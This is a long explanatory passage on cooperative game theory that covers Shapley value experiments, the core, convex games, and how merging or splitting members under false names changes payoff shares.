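The quiz and no-quiz results are almost identical, but they don't show that people don't care whether members earned their position. The deciders didn't know how hard the quiz was or how well anyone had done, and de Clippel and Rozen think that many may have treated the worths as luck in both versions. It is also unclear why the weight was higher in the story version, because that version differed in several ways at once. The situation was more familiar, the sums were ten times larger and the money was imaginary.

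The deciders disagreed a lot, which the average weights don't show. In the quiz version, a third of them split the money exactly equally whenever the total was divisible by three, and the others had an average weight of 0.52. For the deciders whose choices best fitted a mixture, De Clippel and Rozen also identified which of four weights came closest.

| Weight on the Shapley value | Quiz version | Story version |
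|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal split) | 38% | 20% |
| 1/3 | 27% | 21% |
| 2/3 | 24% | 26% |
| 1 (Shapley value) | 5% | 20% |

A team choosing its own α should therefore expect to argue about it.

### When members can earn something alone

In all seven lists, no recipient could earn anything alone. When recipients can, the mixture no longer matches how people divide the payoff. d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, asked online workers to divide 60 gold pieces among three people playing a video game together. After removing careless answers, they had 75 participants in one study and 74 in another.

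The equal split was the most common answer in the first study, where at least 25 of the 75 participants chose it for every list. When participants didn't split equally, they gave much more weight to what members could earn alone than it has in the Shapley value. Two of the lists have the same Shapley value, 30 for A and 15 each for B and C. In the first, A could earn 40 alone, B and C could earn 10 each, and any pair could earn 60. In the second, nobody could earn anything alone, A could earn 45 with either partner, and B and C could earn 15 together. Participants divided the payoff significantly less equally for the first list.

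The 14 participants who chose a division close to 40, 10 and 10 for the first list had a good reason. Those are the members' solo worths, and they add up to the full payoff of 60, so any other division, including the Shapley value, gives someone less than they could earn alone.

That defence does not apply to all of the second study. In one list, A could earn 10 alone and the others nothing. A and B could earn 40 together, A and C could earn 10, and B and C could earn 20. B adds more to C than A does, which makes up for A earning more alone, so the Shapley value gives A and B 25 each and C 10. Everyone gets at least what they could earn alone. But most participants chose divisions between an equal split and giving everything to A, which give B and C the same amount.

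Most divisions violated the null-member axiom here too. Only 11% gave a null member nothing, and the most common small payments were 5, 10 and 15 gold pieces.

Participants' divisions also violated additivity. One test used two lists of worths that were the same except that each member could earn 5 more alone in the second. Subtracting the first list from the second leaves a list in which a member alone earns 5 and every larger group earns 0. Symmetry and efficiency give everyone 0 for that list, so additivity requires the same division of the 60 in both cases. In comparisons of this kind, participants gave the same division only 258 times out of 444, and most of those matches were equal splits.

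This result is consistent with the earlier one because the two experiments tested different consequences of additivity. The axiom applies when a team takes on another project that needs all its members, but also when the added project pays people only if they work apart, which is much harder to imagine.

D'Eon and Larson also tried a broader family of rules that can give solo worths and pair worths different weights. Even with a generous margin of error, these rules described only about 40% of participants, most of whom had split equally every time. Weaker principles held more often. Members who were alike got the same amount in 87% of divisions. A member who never added less than another to any group got at least as much in 89% of divisions in the first study and 96% in the second.

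The setting may have influenced the results. One participant remarked that players of such games usually split their loot evenly regardless of what each contributed, and d'Eon and Larson suggest that a company merger might produce more calculated answers.

The first experiment is the better guide to an all-needed team, because the members of such a team can earn nothing alone. They get equal shares whatever the value of α. But α matters if the list includes someone who isn't needed. If A and B had to share the 100 for their device with C, who has nothing to do with it, a weight of 0.368 would give C about 21 and a weight of 0.613 about 13.

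### Members bargaining for themselves

When team members divide a payoff themselves, rather than leaving it to an outsider, they can refuse a proposed division. In 1954, Gerhard Kalisch, John Milnor, John Nash and Evar Nering published an early experiment in which groups of four to seven people bargained face to face over which groups to form and how to divide the earnings. According to d'Eon and Larson, the players often split equally and rarely exploited a strong position. Personality and the seating around the table also affected the results.

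Later experiments gave the bargaining more structure. *An experiment on the Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) compared two procedures that should both produce the Shapley value on average if everyone plays optimally. In the experiment, 176 students at Osaka University bargained in groups of four. In one of the games, all four members could earn 100 together, three could earn 50 to 60, two 20 to 25, and one alone at most 10.

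The first was Hart and Mas-Colell's random-proposer procedure, in the version where any refusal immediately removes the proposer. The second, which Eyal Winter published in 1994, uses demands instead of offers. Members take turns announcing how much they want for joining a group. Once a group's payoff covers its members' demands, the latest speaker can form it, and the remaining members continue without that group. Anyone left over at the end gets what they could earn alone.

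In theory, the full team always forms, whether members make offers or demands. In the laboratory, it formed in 61.9% of cases with offers and 40.1% with demands. The main problem with demands was that a smaller group formed before the fourth member had spoken.

Among the teams that did form, demands produced shares closer to the Shapley value than offers did. With demands, average shares did not differ significantly from it for three of the four lists. With offers, the averages differed from it for at least three of the four members in every list and were closer to equal shares, partly because proposals became more equal after members had rejected an earlier, less equal one. The good fit for demands leaves out the 60% of cases in which the team did not form.

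One list included a null member. When members made demands, the null member never got anything, because the others refused to pay. When they made offers, the null member got a positive amount on average. Chessa and colleagues suggest that people were uncomfortable offering someone nothing but were willing to turn down a request for money. If so, support for the null-member axiom can depend on who has to make the first proposal.

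*An experiment on demand commitment bargaining* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the 96 students who had used the demand procedure with 168 others who could try again, at a cost, if their first round failed. The full team formed slightly more than half of the time at best, with no significant difference between the versions.

In Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), *An experimental Nash program*, the full team formed more often when participants could keep adjusting their offers or demands during the negotiation than under the strict procedures. It also no longer made much difference whether members made offers or demands. When they could also chat freely, they chose equal division more often.

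A possible explanation is that the strict procedures are fair only on average, so members who are unlucky in the draw for first place may refuse. The Shapley value can be a reasonable average even when people find each individual outcome unfair.

#### One indispensable member

In *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, Lu and Stancsics (2024) studied a team that came close to needing all its members. Three people had five minutes to reach a deal by chat. Nobody could earn anything alone, and the two "small" members could earn nothing without the "big" one. The big member could earn something with either small member, and more with both.

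Suppose the three can earn 100 together and the big member can earn w with one small member. The big member's Shapley value is (100 + w)/3, which is a third of the payoff when w is 0 and 53.33 when w is 60. The nucleolus gives everyone a third when w is at most 33.33, and gives the big member w when w is higher.

In the experiment, the big member's share rose with w, but neither rule predicted the amounts well. Lu and Stancsics found many equal splits and concluded that a mixture of equal split and nucleolus fitted better than one with the Shapley value. Big members got high payoffs only by leaving a small member out. In a separate test, a null member got a fifth of the full team's payoff on average.

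In a similar 1977 experiment by Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth, by contrast, the results came close to the Shapley value. In that experiment, the third member added nothing once one small member had joined the strong one, so there was less reason to include everyone. The participants also had less freedom to talk, and Murnighan and Roth too found that more communication reduced the strong member's share.

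### Opinion, principle and consent

The null-member axiom is a claim about what members deserve, so the experiments do not refute it. A majority can be wrong about what members deserve or misjudge who adds what. People's choices are also an unreliable guide to their principles. When Lu and Stancsics asked participants how far they agreed with the axioms, the answers did not always match the deals they made. The mismatch was clearest for a version of additivity and for the principle that no group should be able to do better by leaving.

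Opinion matters more when members have to agree to the division. De Clippel and Rozen suggest that a musician who considers an offer unfair might refuse to play or play with less effort, though they did not test this. In the Osaka experiments, members could refuse offers and some did, and every refusal put the joint payoff at risk. A team that wants to use the Shapley value should therefore find out beforehand whether its members accept the null-member axiom, especially if one of them adds little.

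D'Eon and Larson propose using experiments to find weaker axioms that people respect. Such axioms would usually allow a range of divisions instead of a single one, but a range can be enough to start a negotiation. A simple principle is also easier to explain to members than a formula fitted to survey answers.

A team that prefers a single answer can estimate its own α, for example by asking neutral people to divide a fee among three members, one of whom adds nothing. If that member's average share is a fraction z of the fee, α is 1 − 3z. In the quiz version, that member's average of $11.34 out of $60 gives an α of 0.43, while all the lists together give 0.37, so it is better to ask several questions than one.

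The team should then check that nobody would do better alone. For example, when A could buy a copy of B's half of the device, A could earn 80 alone and had a Shapley value of 90. With a weight of 0.613, A would get only about 75 and should leave the team. Any weight below 0.75 would also give A less than 80.

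## When some members can be replaced

In the last example, A could leave because a supplier outside the team sold copies of B's half of the device. A replacement can also come from inside the team. Suppose A holds one half, while B and C each hold a copy of the other half. The buyer still pays 100 for a single device. A can build it with either B or C and gains nothing from having both. B and C can build nothing without A.

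| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B, A, C | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 66.67 | 16.67 | 16.67 |

Without C, A and B would get 50 each. Adding C lowers B's share by 33.33 and raises A's and C's shares by 16.67 each. Game theorists call this the glove game, because the same problem arises with one left glove and two right gloves.

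### One essential member and several partners

Now suppose a team has one essential member and m partners, any one of whom is enough. The essential member adds the whole payoff except when arriving first, which happens in 1/(m + 1) of the orders. A partner adds the payoff only by arriving second, right after the essential member. The essential member comes first with probability 1/(m + 1), and a given partner then comes next with probability 1/m. For a payoff of 1, the Shapley values are:

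essential member: m / (m + 1)

each partner: 1 / (m(m + 1))

| Partners | Essential member | Each partner | All partners together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 1/90 | 1/10 |

A hospital that listed its only surgeon and nine available nurses as members would thus give the surgeon 90% of the credit for an operation. A partner's counterfactual contribution changes much more abruptly. It is the whole payoff when there is only one partner, but 0 for each partner as soon as there are two.

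#### Partners who add different amounts

Often a second partner adds something, but less than the first. Shapley treated this case in 1967 as a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own no land. Write f(l) for the value of the crop with l peasants at work. The landlord is equally likely to arrive in any position and adds f(l) after l peasants, so with m peasants the landlord's share is a simple average:

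landlord's share = [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(m)] / (m + 1)

The landlord gets the average of what zero, one, two and three peasants can harvest on the land, and the peasants split the rest of the full crop equally. If one peasant can harvest 60, two 90 and three 100, the landlord gets (0 + 60 + 90 + 100)/4 = 62.50 and each peasant gets 12.50. If the work is heavy, so that one peasant can harvest only 10 and two only 40, the landlord gets 37.50 and each peasant gets 20.83. The full crop is 100 in both cases, but the peasants get more when the work is heavy because they are harder to replace.

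The formula also covers teams that need several partners but not all of them. Suppose an organiser has four assistants, and the payoff of 100 requires the organiser and at least j assistants. The organiser adds 100 if at least j assistants have already arrived, and nothing otherwise.

| Assistants required | Organiser | Each assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 80 | 5 |
| 2 of 4 | 60 | 10 |
| 3 of 4 | 40 | 15 |
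| 4 of 4 | 20 | 20 |

The organiser's advantage shrinks with each additional assistant the job requires, and it disappears when the team needs everyone.

### Teams with a quorum

In some teams, nobody is essential. Suppose five people hold keys to a safe containing 100, and any three keys open it. The third person to arrive adds the 100. Each of the five is third in a fifth of the possible arrival orders, so each gets 20.

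The shares are the same whether the safe needs one key or all five. In general, if any k of n members can produce the payoff, each gets 1/n of it, whatever k is. A lower k makes every member easier to replace, but by the same amount, and the shares must still add up to the whole payoff.

Adding one person to a team can sharply change everyone's counterfactual contribution. If a payoff of 100 requires three keyholders and there are exactly three, each one's counterfactual contribution is 100. If a fourth person gets a key, everyone's counterfactual contribution falls to 0, while their Shapley value falls only from 33.33 to 25. The Shapley value also gives Newton and Leibniz half the credit each for calculus, because either could have given it to the world alone, making them a team of two with a quorum of one.

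Serrano considers a parliament with 100 seats, where a majority is 51. If two parties have 46 seats each, a third has 5 and three others have 1 each, any two of the three largest parties form a majority, and the single-seat parties never make a difference. Each of the three largest parties therefore has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though one of them has only 5 seats. If two parties instead have 48 seats each and four have 1 each, the large parties have values of 0.3 each and the small ones 0.1 each. Together, the small parties hold 4% of the seats but have 40% of the power, because the large parties compete for their votes.

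### Could a group do better by leaving?

Members who can do without some of the others may prefer to leave with a smaller group. The *core* is the set of divisions under which no group could earn more that way. If xᵢ is member i's share, a division is in the core if it meets two conditions:

sum of xᵢ over the full team N = v(N)

sum of xᵢ over the members of S ≥ v(S), for every group S

Serrano traces the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote of "final settlements" in 1881. Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in the 1950s.

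In the core, no member can get more than their counterfactual contribution. If everyone except member i left together, they could earn v(N without i). A division in the core must give them at least that much, so the most it can leave for i is v(N) − v(N without i), which is i's counterfactual contribution.

When every member is needed, this limit is the whole payoff for each of them, and every smaller group is worth 0. Every division without negative shares is therefore in the core. A and B could split their 100 equally, or A could take all of it, and neither would do better by leaving. Stability doesn't help them choose among these divisions, whereas the Shapley value selects one.

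When B and C hold copies of the same half, each has a limit of 0, so A must get everything. If B got even 1, A and C would share only 99, though they could earn 100 without B.

When any two of three keyholders can open the safe, each keyholder's limit is 0, but there is 100 to divide, so no division is stable and the core is empty. The core is also empty for any other quorum team with more members than the quorum requires.

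An empty core can lead to endless counter-offers. *The Core and the Equal Division Core* (Shinoda and Funaki, 2025) gives an example in which three firms can earn 120 together. Firms A and B can earn 100 as a pair, A and C 80, and B and C 70. If C proposes 40 each, A and B can leave and take 50 each. C can then offer A 60 and keep 20, which gives both more than the previous deal. B can respond in turn, and whatever the deal, some pair can do better with another. The Shapley value still gives a division, about 47 for A, 42 for B and 32 for C, but it wouldn't end the bargaining, because A and B could still earn more as a pair.

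#### One glove too many

Shapley (1958), in *The Solutions of a Symmetric Market Game*, worked out the core for glove markets of any size. If equal numbers of people own left and right gloves, any common price for a right glove between $0 and $1 is stable, with the left-glove owners getting the rest of each dollar. If the numbers differ, the scarcer side gets everything. His 1967 paper gives the Shapley values, shown here in cents per owner:

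| Left-glove owners | Right-glove owners | Shapley value, left | Shapley value, right | Core, left and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 100 and 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 88.9 | 1.4 | 100 and 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 50 | 50 | any split of 100 |
| 7 | 8 | 61.0 | 34.1 | 100 and 0 |

With seven owners on each side, adding one right glove leaves the right-glove owners with nothing in the core, but reduces their share under the Shapley value by only about a third.

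Shapley argued for leaving the larger side something. The eight right-glove owners could agree to keep two of their group out of the market. Right gloves would then be scarcer than left ones, six to seven, and their owners could demand the full dollar for each pair. If they shared the resulting $6 with the two who stayed out, each of the eight would get 75 cents instead of nothing. The market would make six pairs instead of seven, wasting a dollar, but the threat is credible. The core does not account for this threat, since it depends only on what a group could earn by leaving. The Shapley value does not describe such manoeuvres, but Shapley argued that it measures the potential for them.

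#### The musicians' evening

The only division of the musicians' earnings in the core is the nucleolus, which gives them 500, 300 and 100. The Shapley value gives them 400, 300 and 200, so musicians 1 and 2 get 700 together, less than the 800 they could earn as a duo. Musician 3 gets 200, twice the 100 that he or she adds to the duo's earnings.

The Shapley values are halfway between the core division and an equal split of 300 each. De Clippel and Rozen show that this always happens when none of the three people can earn anything alone and the core contains only one division.

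### When contributions grow with the group

The musicians' Shapley values are stable only if the trio earns enough. Suppose the duos still earn 800, 600 and 400. Each extra dollar for the trio raises every musician's Shapley value by a third of a dollar, so musicians 1 and 2 together gain two thirds. When the trio earns 900, their combined value is 100 less than they could earn as a duo, so the trio would have to earn 150 more for the values to be stable.

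| Trio's fee | Does a stable division exist? | Are the Shapley values stable? | Do contributions always grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 to 899 | no | no | no |
| 900 to 1,049 | yes | no | no |
| 1,050 to 1,399 | yes | yes | no |
| 1,400 or more | yes | yes | yes |

The last column refers to Shapley's proof, in *Cores of convex games* (1971), that the Shapley value of a convex game is always in the core. A game is *convex* if a member's marginal contribution never falls when the group they join gets larger. In symbols, v(S and i) − v(S) ≤ v(T and i) − v(T) whenever T includes everyone in S and neither includes i.

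Oyama (2023), in *Cores of Convex Games*, gives a short proof that the Shapley value of a convex game is in the core. Suppose members 1, 2 and 3 arrive in that order, and each gets what he or she adds. Members 1 and 3 could do better by leaving only if they got less than v(1, 3) between them, which is what they would add in total if they arrived without member 2. Member 1 adds the same either way. Member 3 arrives after both 1 and 2, and in a convex game adds at least as much to them as to member 1 alone. Members 1 and 3 therefore get at least v(1, 3) between them. The same reasoning works for any group and any order, so each order produces a division in the core. Since every group gets at least its worth in each order, it also does so in the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value.

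The divisions from the individual orders are also the corners of the core, and every other stable division is a weighted average of them. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, describes the value of a convex game as the centre of gravity of these points. An all-needed team is convex, because a member's contribution is 0 until everyone else is there. The corners of its core are the divisions that give everything to one person, and the equal split is their average.

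When the landlord's harvest is heavy work, successive peasants add 10, 30 and 60, so the game is convex and the Shapley value is stable. When the work is light, they add 60, 30 and 10, and each peasant's Shapley value is 12.50. This division is unstable because the landlord and two peasants get 87.50 between them but could harvest 90 without the third. The most that a stable division can pay each peasant is 10, which is also the wage a competitive labour market would pay.

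#### Less demanding conditions

A game's Shapley value can be stable even if the game is not convex. Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, studied teams of three in which combining separate groups never reduces what they can earn. In these teams, the Shapley value is stable exactly when no member's value is larger than that member's counterfactual contribution. Only the pair with the largest joint surplus needs checking, because if those two have no reason to leave, neither does anyone else.

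Dehez and Pacini also calculated that, if all possible worths are equally likely, the Shapley value is stable in 64% of the games that have a stable division, while only 30% of those games are convex. These figures don't measure how common instability is in real teams, where the possible worths are not equally likely.

For larger teams, *Weighted Average-convexity and Cooperative Games* (2022) describes a condition that Iñarra and Usategui introduced in 1993. It requires only that the combined contributions of each group's members grow, so one member's contribution can fall if the others' rise enough to make up for it. The musicians would meet this condition if the trio fee were 1,300 instead of 1,400.

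### Is an unstable split a bad one?

*A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (2025) argues on practical grounds that when stable divisions exist, it seems reasonable to look for one. De Clippel and Rozen also mention the moral argument that the core respects the property rights of individuals and groups, so a division outside it takes something from people who deserve it. On this view, musicians 1 and 2 are entitled to the 800 they could earn without musician 3, and the Shapley value deprives them of 100.

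Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that it measures what members add and does not predict who will leave. Serrano likewise treats the core as a prediction, but not the Shapley value. Musician 3 could earn 600 with musician 1 or 400 with musician 2. The Shapley value depends on both amounts, while the threat by musicians 1 and 2 to leave depends on neither.

This reply is good when the purpose is to assign credit, because once the trio has played, nobody can undo their part in the evening by leaving. It is poor when the musicians have to agree on the money beforehand and the duo job is available. If musician 3 is offered a share of 200, musicians 1 and 2 may take the duo job, and the three of them together would then earn 100 less than they could have.

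Stability is not a sufficient standard of fairness either. It allows A to take the full 100 even when B's half of the device is just as indispensable. When C has a copy of B's half, B and C must both get nothing for the division to be stable, even though one of them supplies half of the finished device. A could instead toss a coin to choose a partner and pay the winner 33.33. B and C would then each get 16.67 on average, which is their Shapley value. This is fair to both before the toss, but it is unlikely to last because the loser would have a reason to offer A the same part for 30.

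#### What bargainers do

Experiments give some support to the core as a prediction of how people bargain. Shinoda and Funaki had students at Waseda University in Tokyo bargain in groups of three, with everyone free to make an offer at any time. The full team was much more likely to form when the core was not empty, and in those cases the agreements were often in the core.

In one of their games, the full team could earn 120 and the pairs 90, 70 and 50. The Shapley values are 50 for A, 40 for B and 30 for C. This division is just stable, because A and B together get exactly the 90 they could earn as a pair. Some agreements failed even a milder test, which requires that no group can do better by leaving and splitting what it earns equally. In most of these cases, the bargainers overlooked what the lowest-earning pair could do.

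The core is a less accurate prediction when it gives everything to one person. *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study* (Murnighan and Roth, 1977) reports an experiment with one essential member and two weaker ones. The results differed significantly from the core, but were closer to it in conditions that encouraged competition. When participants could not send messages, the essential member's earnings rose over time.

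Murnighan and Roth (1978), in *Large Group Bargaining in a Characteristic Function Game*, repeated the experiment with groups of seven to twelve. The essential member's earnings rose over the seven rounds and approached the core, except in groups of seven and eight whose members could communicate. Overall, they found results very close to the Shapley value. But groups this large do not sharply distinguish the Shapley value from the core, because with six to eleven interchangeable partners the Shapley value gives the essential member 86% to 92% of the payoff and the core gives 100%.

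#### Using the core as a check

A team that has to agree on pay in advance can calculate the Shapley value and compare what each group would get with what it could earn alone. If a group would get less, the difference is what it would cost to keep that group. For the musicians, the only stable solution is to move 100 from musician 3 to musician 1, which halves musician 3's pay and leaves musician 2's unchanged. Teams that want a rule for finding a stable division can use the nucleolus, which is always in the core unless the core is empty.

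They can also change what they would get by leaving. If all three musicians sign a contract to play only as a trio that evening, they give up the duo fees, and nobody can do better by leaving a division of 400, 300 and 200. But musicians 1 and 2 would have little reason to sign before they knew their shares, so the 800 would still affect the contract negotiation.

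## Counting one contributor as two, or two as one

A member can change the split by changing how many members he or she counts as. Suppose A's half of the device consists of a case and a motor, and A enters each part through a separate company. The device now needs three members, so each gets a third of the 100. A owns two of them and collects 66.67 instead of 50, although the parts, the buyer and the price haven't changed.

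If a device needs parts from A and one other contributor, and A enters as k companies that each hold a needed part, A gets k/(k + 1) of the payoff. In a team that needs all n members, one who enters as k members raises their share from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). For example, one of ten needed members who enters as two gets 18.2% of the payoff instead of 10%. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) gives the gain as a multiple of the original share, nk/(n + k − 1).

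Merging has the opposite effect. Two of n needed members get 2/n between them, but only 1/(n − 1) if they merge.

| Members needed | Two members' joint share, separately | Their share as one member |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 40% | 25% |
| 10 | 20% | 11.1% |

### The joint-bargaining paradox

Two players who merge into a single bargaining unit tend to weaken their position, which seems paradoxical because people usually join forces to gain strength. John Harsanyi pointed this out in his 1977 book *Rational Behavior and Bargaining Equilibrium in Games and Social Situations*, as summarised by Knudsen and Østerdal in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (2005). He was discussing the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains. When three people divide 100, the product has three factors and is largest when each person gets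 a third. If two of them send one representative, the product has two factors and is largest when each side gets half, so the pair's combined share falls from two thirds to half.

Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, discusses an explanation by Chae and Heidhues, who argue that people who merge give up several "rights to talk" for a single one. In the random-proposer procedure, this right is the chance to make a proposal. Three separate members each propose a third of the time, but if B and C act as one, A proposes half of the time.

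Vidal-Puga changed the procedure so that a unit's chance of proposing is proportional to the number of people in it. B and C then keep two thirds of the payoff when the team needs all three members, and the paradox disappears. But the new procedure rewards people for bringing along someone who contributes nothing. If only A and B are needed for the device and B forms a unit with C, who has no parts, A expects 33.33, B 58.33 and C 8.33. Vidal-Puga defends this by quoting an example from Hart and Mordecai Kurz, "I will have to check this with my wife/husband". Saying this can help a negotiator because the other side must convince two people. This plausibly describes some negotiations, but it is a poor reason to give C credit for the device.

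Another reply is that allies need not act as one person. In *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai describes earlier work with Watanabe in which allies could sign a contract to share their payoffs and still negotiate individually. Such an alliance doesn't change the division if everyone values each extra dollar equally.

An alliance can even help its members when some people value each extra dollar less than the last. In Imai's example, one person values money in proportion to the amount, and the other two value it by its square root. Without an alliance, the Nash solution gives the first person half of the money and the other two a quarter each. If those two send a single representative, their combined share falls from a half to a third. If they instead sign a contract under which one partner's pay rises steeply with their combined share, that partner bargains harder, and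 together they get two thirds.

The limited experimental evidence is inconclusive. In *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, two participants could bargain with a third separately or together. They often chose to do so together, although in theory only one of them stood to gain. Bargaining together did not significantly change their own payoffs, but it reduced the third participant's.

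### When merging pays

When B and C hold copies of the same half, they get 16.67 each, or 33.33 together, because A needs only one of them. If they merge, A needs the merged member, who gets 50. In general, m such partners together get 1/(m + 1) of the payoff, or half of it if they merge. Nine available nurses would raise their joint credit from 10% to 50% by merging.

Joint surpluses explain why the direction changes. Suppose two people share a joint surplus with others, so that t members produce it in all. Separately, the two get 2/t of it, and merged they get 1/(t − 1). Merging therefore costs them this fraction of the surplus:

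(t − 2) / (t(t − 1))

If the surplus is negative, merging saves them the same fraction of it. Merging doesn't change what they get from a surplus that involves only one of them, or from one that the two of them produce without anyone else.

In a team of three, the effect of a merger depends only on the trio's surplus. Two members who merge lose one sixth of that surplus if it is positive and gain one sixth of its size if it is negative. If the device needs three different parts, the trio's surplus is 100, so any two members lose 16.67 by merging. If B and C hold copies of the same part, the surplus is −100, and any two members gain 16.67. The musicians' trio has a surplus of −900, so any two of them would gain 150 by performing as a single act. Musicians 1 and 2, for example, would get 850 instead of 700.

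The landlord's three peasants face the same choice when they consider forming a union that bargains as one member. If the harvest is light work, the union would raise their total from 37.50 to 50. If the work is heavy, it would lower their total from 62.50 to 50. Chae and Heidhues (2004), in *A group bargaining solution*, similarly conclude that the paradox arises in pure bargaining, where everyone must agree, but that bargaining as a group can benefit the group in other situations.

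In a parliament, the effect depends on the majority required. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of three parties with 2 votes each, one of which splits into two parties with 1 vote each.

| Votes required, out of 6 | Party's Shapley value before the split | The two new parties' total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
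| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A party that splits in two can at most double its total Shapley value, but it can also cut that value by a factor that grows with the number of parties. Finding out whether a profitable split exists is computationally hard in general. This offers little protection against strategic splitting in a real parliament, where the numbers of votes are small enough to make the calculation manageable.

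### Where the count is open to choice

A and B's parts are easy to count, but most joint projects allow several reasonable lists of contributors. Suppose two laboratories write a paper together and each names one author. If authors share credit equally, each laboratory gets half. If one laboratory instead names three authors, it gets three quarters.

Managers can have the same effect without meaning to. If B's employer divides B's job into four necessary steps and lists a different person for each, A's share falls from 50 to 20.

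In the vaccination programme, if the state government counts as one member, the non-profit that sent the reminders gets credit for 250,000 of the 500,000 extra vaccinations. *Shapley values* then supposes that the government side consists of ten organisations, all of them necessary. The credit is now split equally among eleven members instead of two, so the non-profit gets 45,454. Its reminders cost $100,000, so its cost per credited vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20.

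The non-profit still looks cheaper than any of the government bodies, at about $17 per vaccination. Commenters on the essay objected that this comparison matters less than the one between projects, since that is the choice donors mostly face. Each project has its own list of partners, and a factor of five that depends on how finely someone divided a government could easily reverse the choice. The objection is serious because a donor who compares Shapley costs across charities needs to know that the same kind of body counts as one member in each, and national bureaucracies differ too much to make that easy.

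Deliberate splitting is a particular worry when contributors are anonymous. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* concerns payments to data suppliers, one of whom might submit a data set under two names. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls a similar tactic the "shell company attack" and proves that, under a condition on how worth varies with the amount of data, dividing a group of data into subgroups raises the group's total value.

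A contributor can gain by using two names even when each extra batch of data is worth less than the last. Suppose one batch is worth 10, two are worth 16 and three are worth 20. If A owns two batches and B owns one, A gets 13 and B gets 7. If A submits the two batches under different names, each of the three gets 6.67, so A gets 13.33. The gain is small because the joint surplus of the three batches is only 2.

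### Grouping members into units

One remedy is to divide the payoff between units first and then within each unit. Owen published a rule of this kind in 1977, now known as the *Owen value*. It averages only over orders of arrival in which the members of each unit arrive one after another. Suppose the device needs A, B and C, and B and C form a unit. The possible orders are ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA. A comes last in two of them, and B and C in one each, so A gets 50 and B and C get 25 each.

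If B and C are two companies with the same owner, Owen's rule removes the owner's gain from splitting. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) found that several other two-level rules all give the same division when the whole team must agree, so the result for such teams does not depend on the details of Owen's rule.

To use the Owen value, someone must know who belongs together, and a person using false names conceals this. The Owen value also treats real and sham alliances alike. Classing B and C as a unit lowers their combined payoff by 16.67 if they are independent people who happen to share an office, but raises it by 16.67 if they hold copies of the same part.

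A compromise is to let a unit's size partly determine its share. In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) derived from a few axioms a family of solutions in which a unit with c members has bargaining power proportional to c raised to a fixed exponent. When A bargains with the unit of B and C, an exponent of 0 gives the unit 50, as the Owen value does. An exponent of 1 gives it 66.67, as if its members were separate, and an exponent of one half gives it 58.58. The axioms don't determine the exponent, so A and the unit would have to agree on it.

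### The Banzhaf value and merged pairs

The Banzhaf value, which averages a member's contributions over all groups with equal weight, gives a merged pair exactly the sum of what its two members got before. Suppose i and j join a group S together. Their combined contribution is the same whether i or j comes first, so it equals the average over the two orders. That average gives equal weight to i's contribution when joining S alone and when joining S with j already there. The Banzhaf value also weights these two cases equally, because j is equally likely to be present or absent. The same reasoning applies to j. Ehud Lehrer used a condition on merging pairs, along with three standard axioms, to single out this value in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988).

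In the device example, A and B have Banzhaf values of 50 each. If A splits in two, each of the three members gets 25, so A's total is still 50, but B's value halves and 25 of the payoff is left unassigned. If A splits in three, each of the four members gets 12.50, and A's total falls to 37.50. The Banzhaf value is exactly neutral only when two members merge into one or one splits into two.

Scaling the values up to pay out the whole 100 would bring back the gain from splitting. Three members with 25 each would get 33.33 each, so A, as two of the three, would again have 66.67. Aziz and colleagues find the same kind of gain for the rescaled Banzhaf index. When one of three needed parties splits in two, its share rises from a third to a half.

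A commenter on the charity essay suggested using the Banzhaf value to avoid arbitrary groupings, but it makes the non-profit's problem much worse. With the government as one member, the non-profit's value is again 250,000 vaccinations. With ten government bodies, the non-profit makes a difference only if all ten are present, which happens in one of 1,024 groups, so its value falls to about 488. The Banzhaf value's neutrality means that a pair's total stays the same when the pair merges or splits, but other members' values can still change.

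### Why no rule solves the problem

If a rule pays out the whole payoff and treats identical members alike, it must give each of two needed members a half and each of three a third. A therefore always gains by entering as two members, because A's total share rises from a half to two thirds. A rule can prevent this only by leaving some of the money undivided, treating identical members differently, or using information about who is behind each name.

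Knudsen and Østerdal proved that the conflict also arises in teams whose members can all earn something alone. Their example considers a rule under which no group gains or loses by merging. Members 1 and 2 can earn 1 each alone and 4 as a pair. Member 3 can earn 2 alone and 3 with either of the others, and all three together can earn 6.

- If members 1 and 2 merge, the team consists of one member worth 4 and one worth 2, who earn 6 together. Merging two of three identical members who earn 2 each would produce the same team. Identical members must get 2 each, so member 3 gets 2, and members 1 and 2, who are alike, also get 2 each.
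- If members 2 and 3 merge instead, the team consists of one member worth 3 and one worth 1, who earn 6 together. Merging three of four identical members would also produce this team, if the four earned 1 each alone, no more than that in pairs or threes, and 6 all together. Each of the four must get 1.50, so the merged member gets 4.50.

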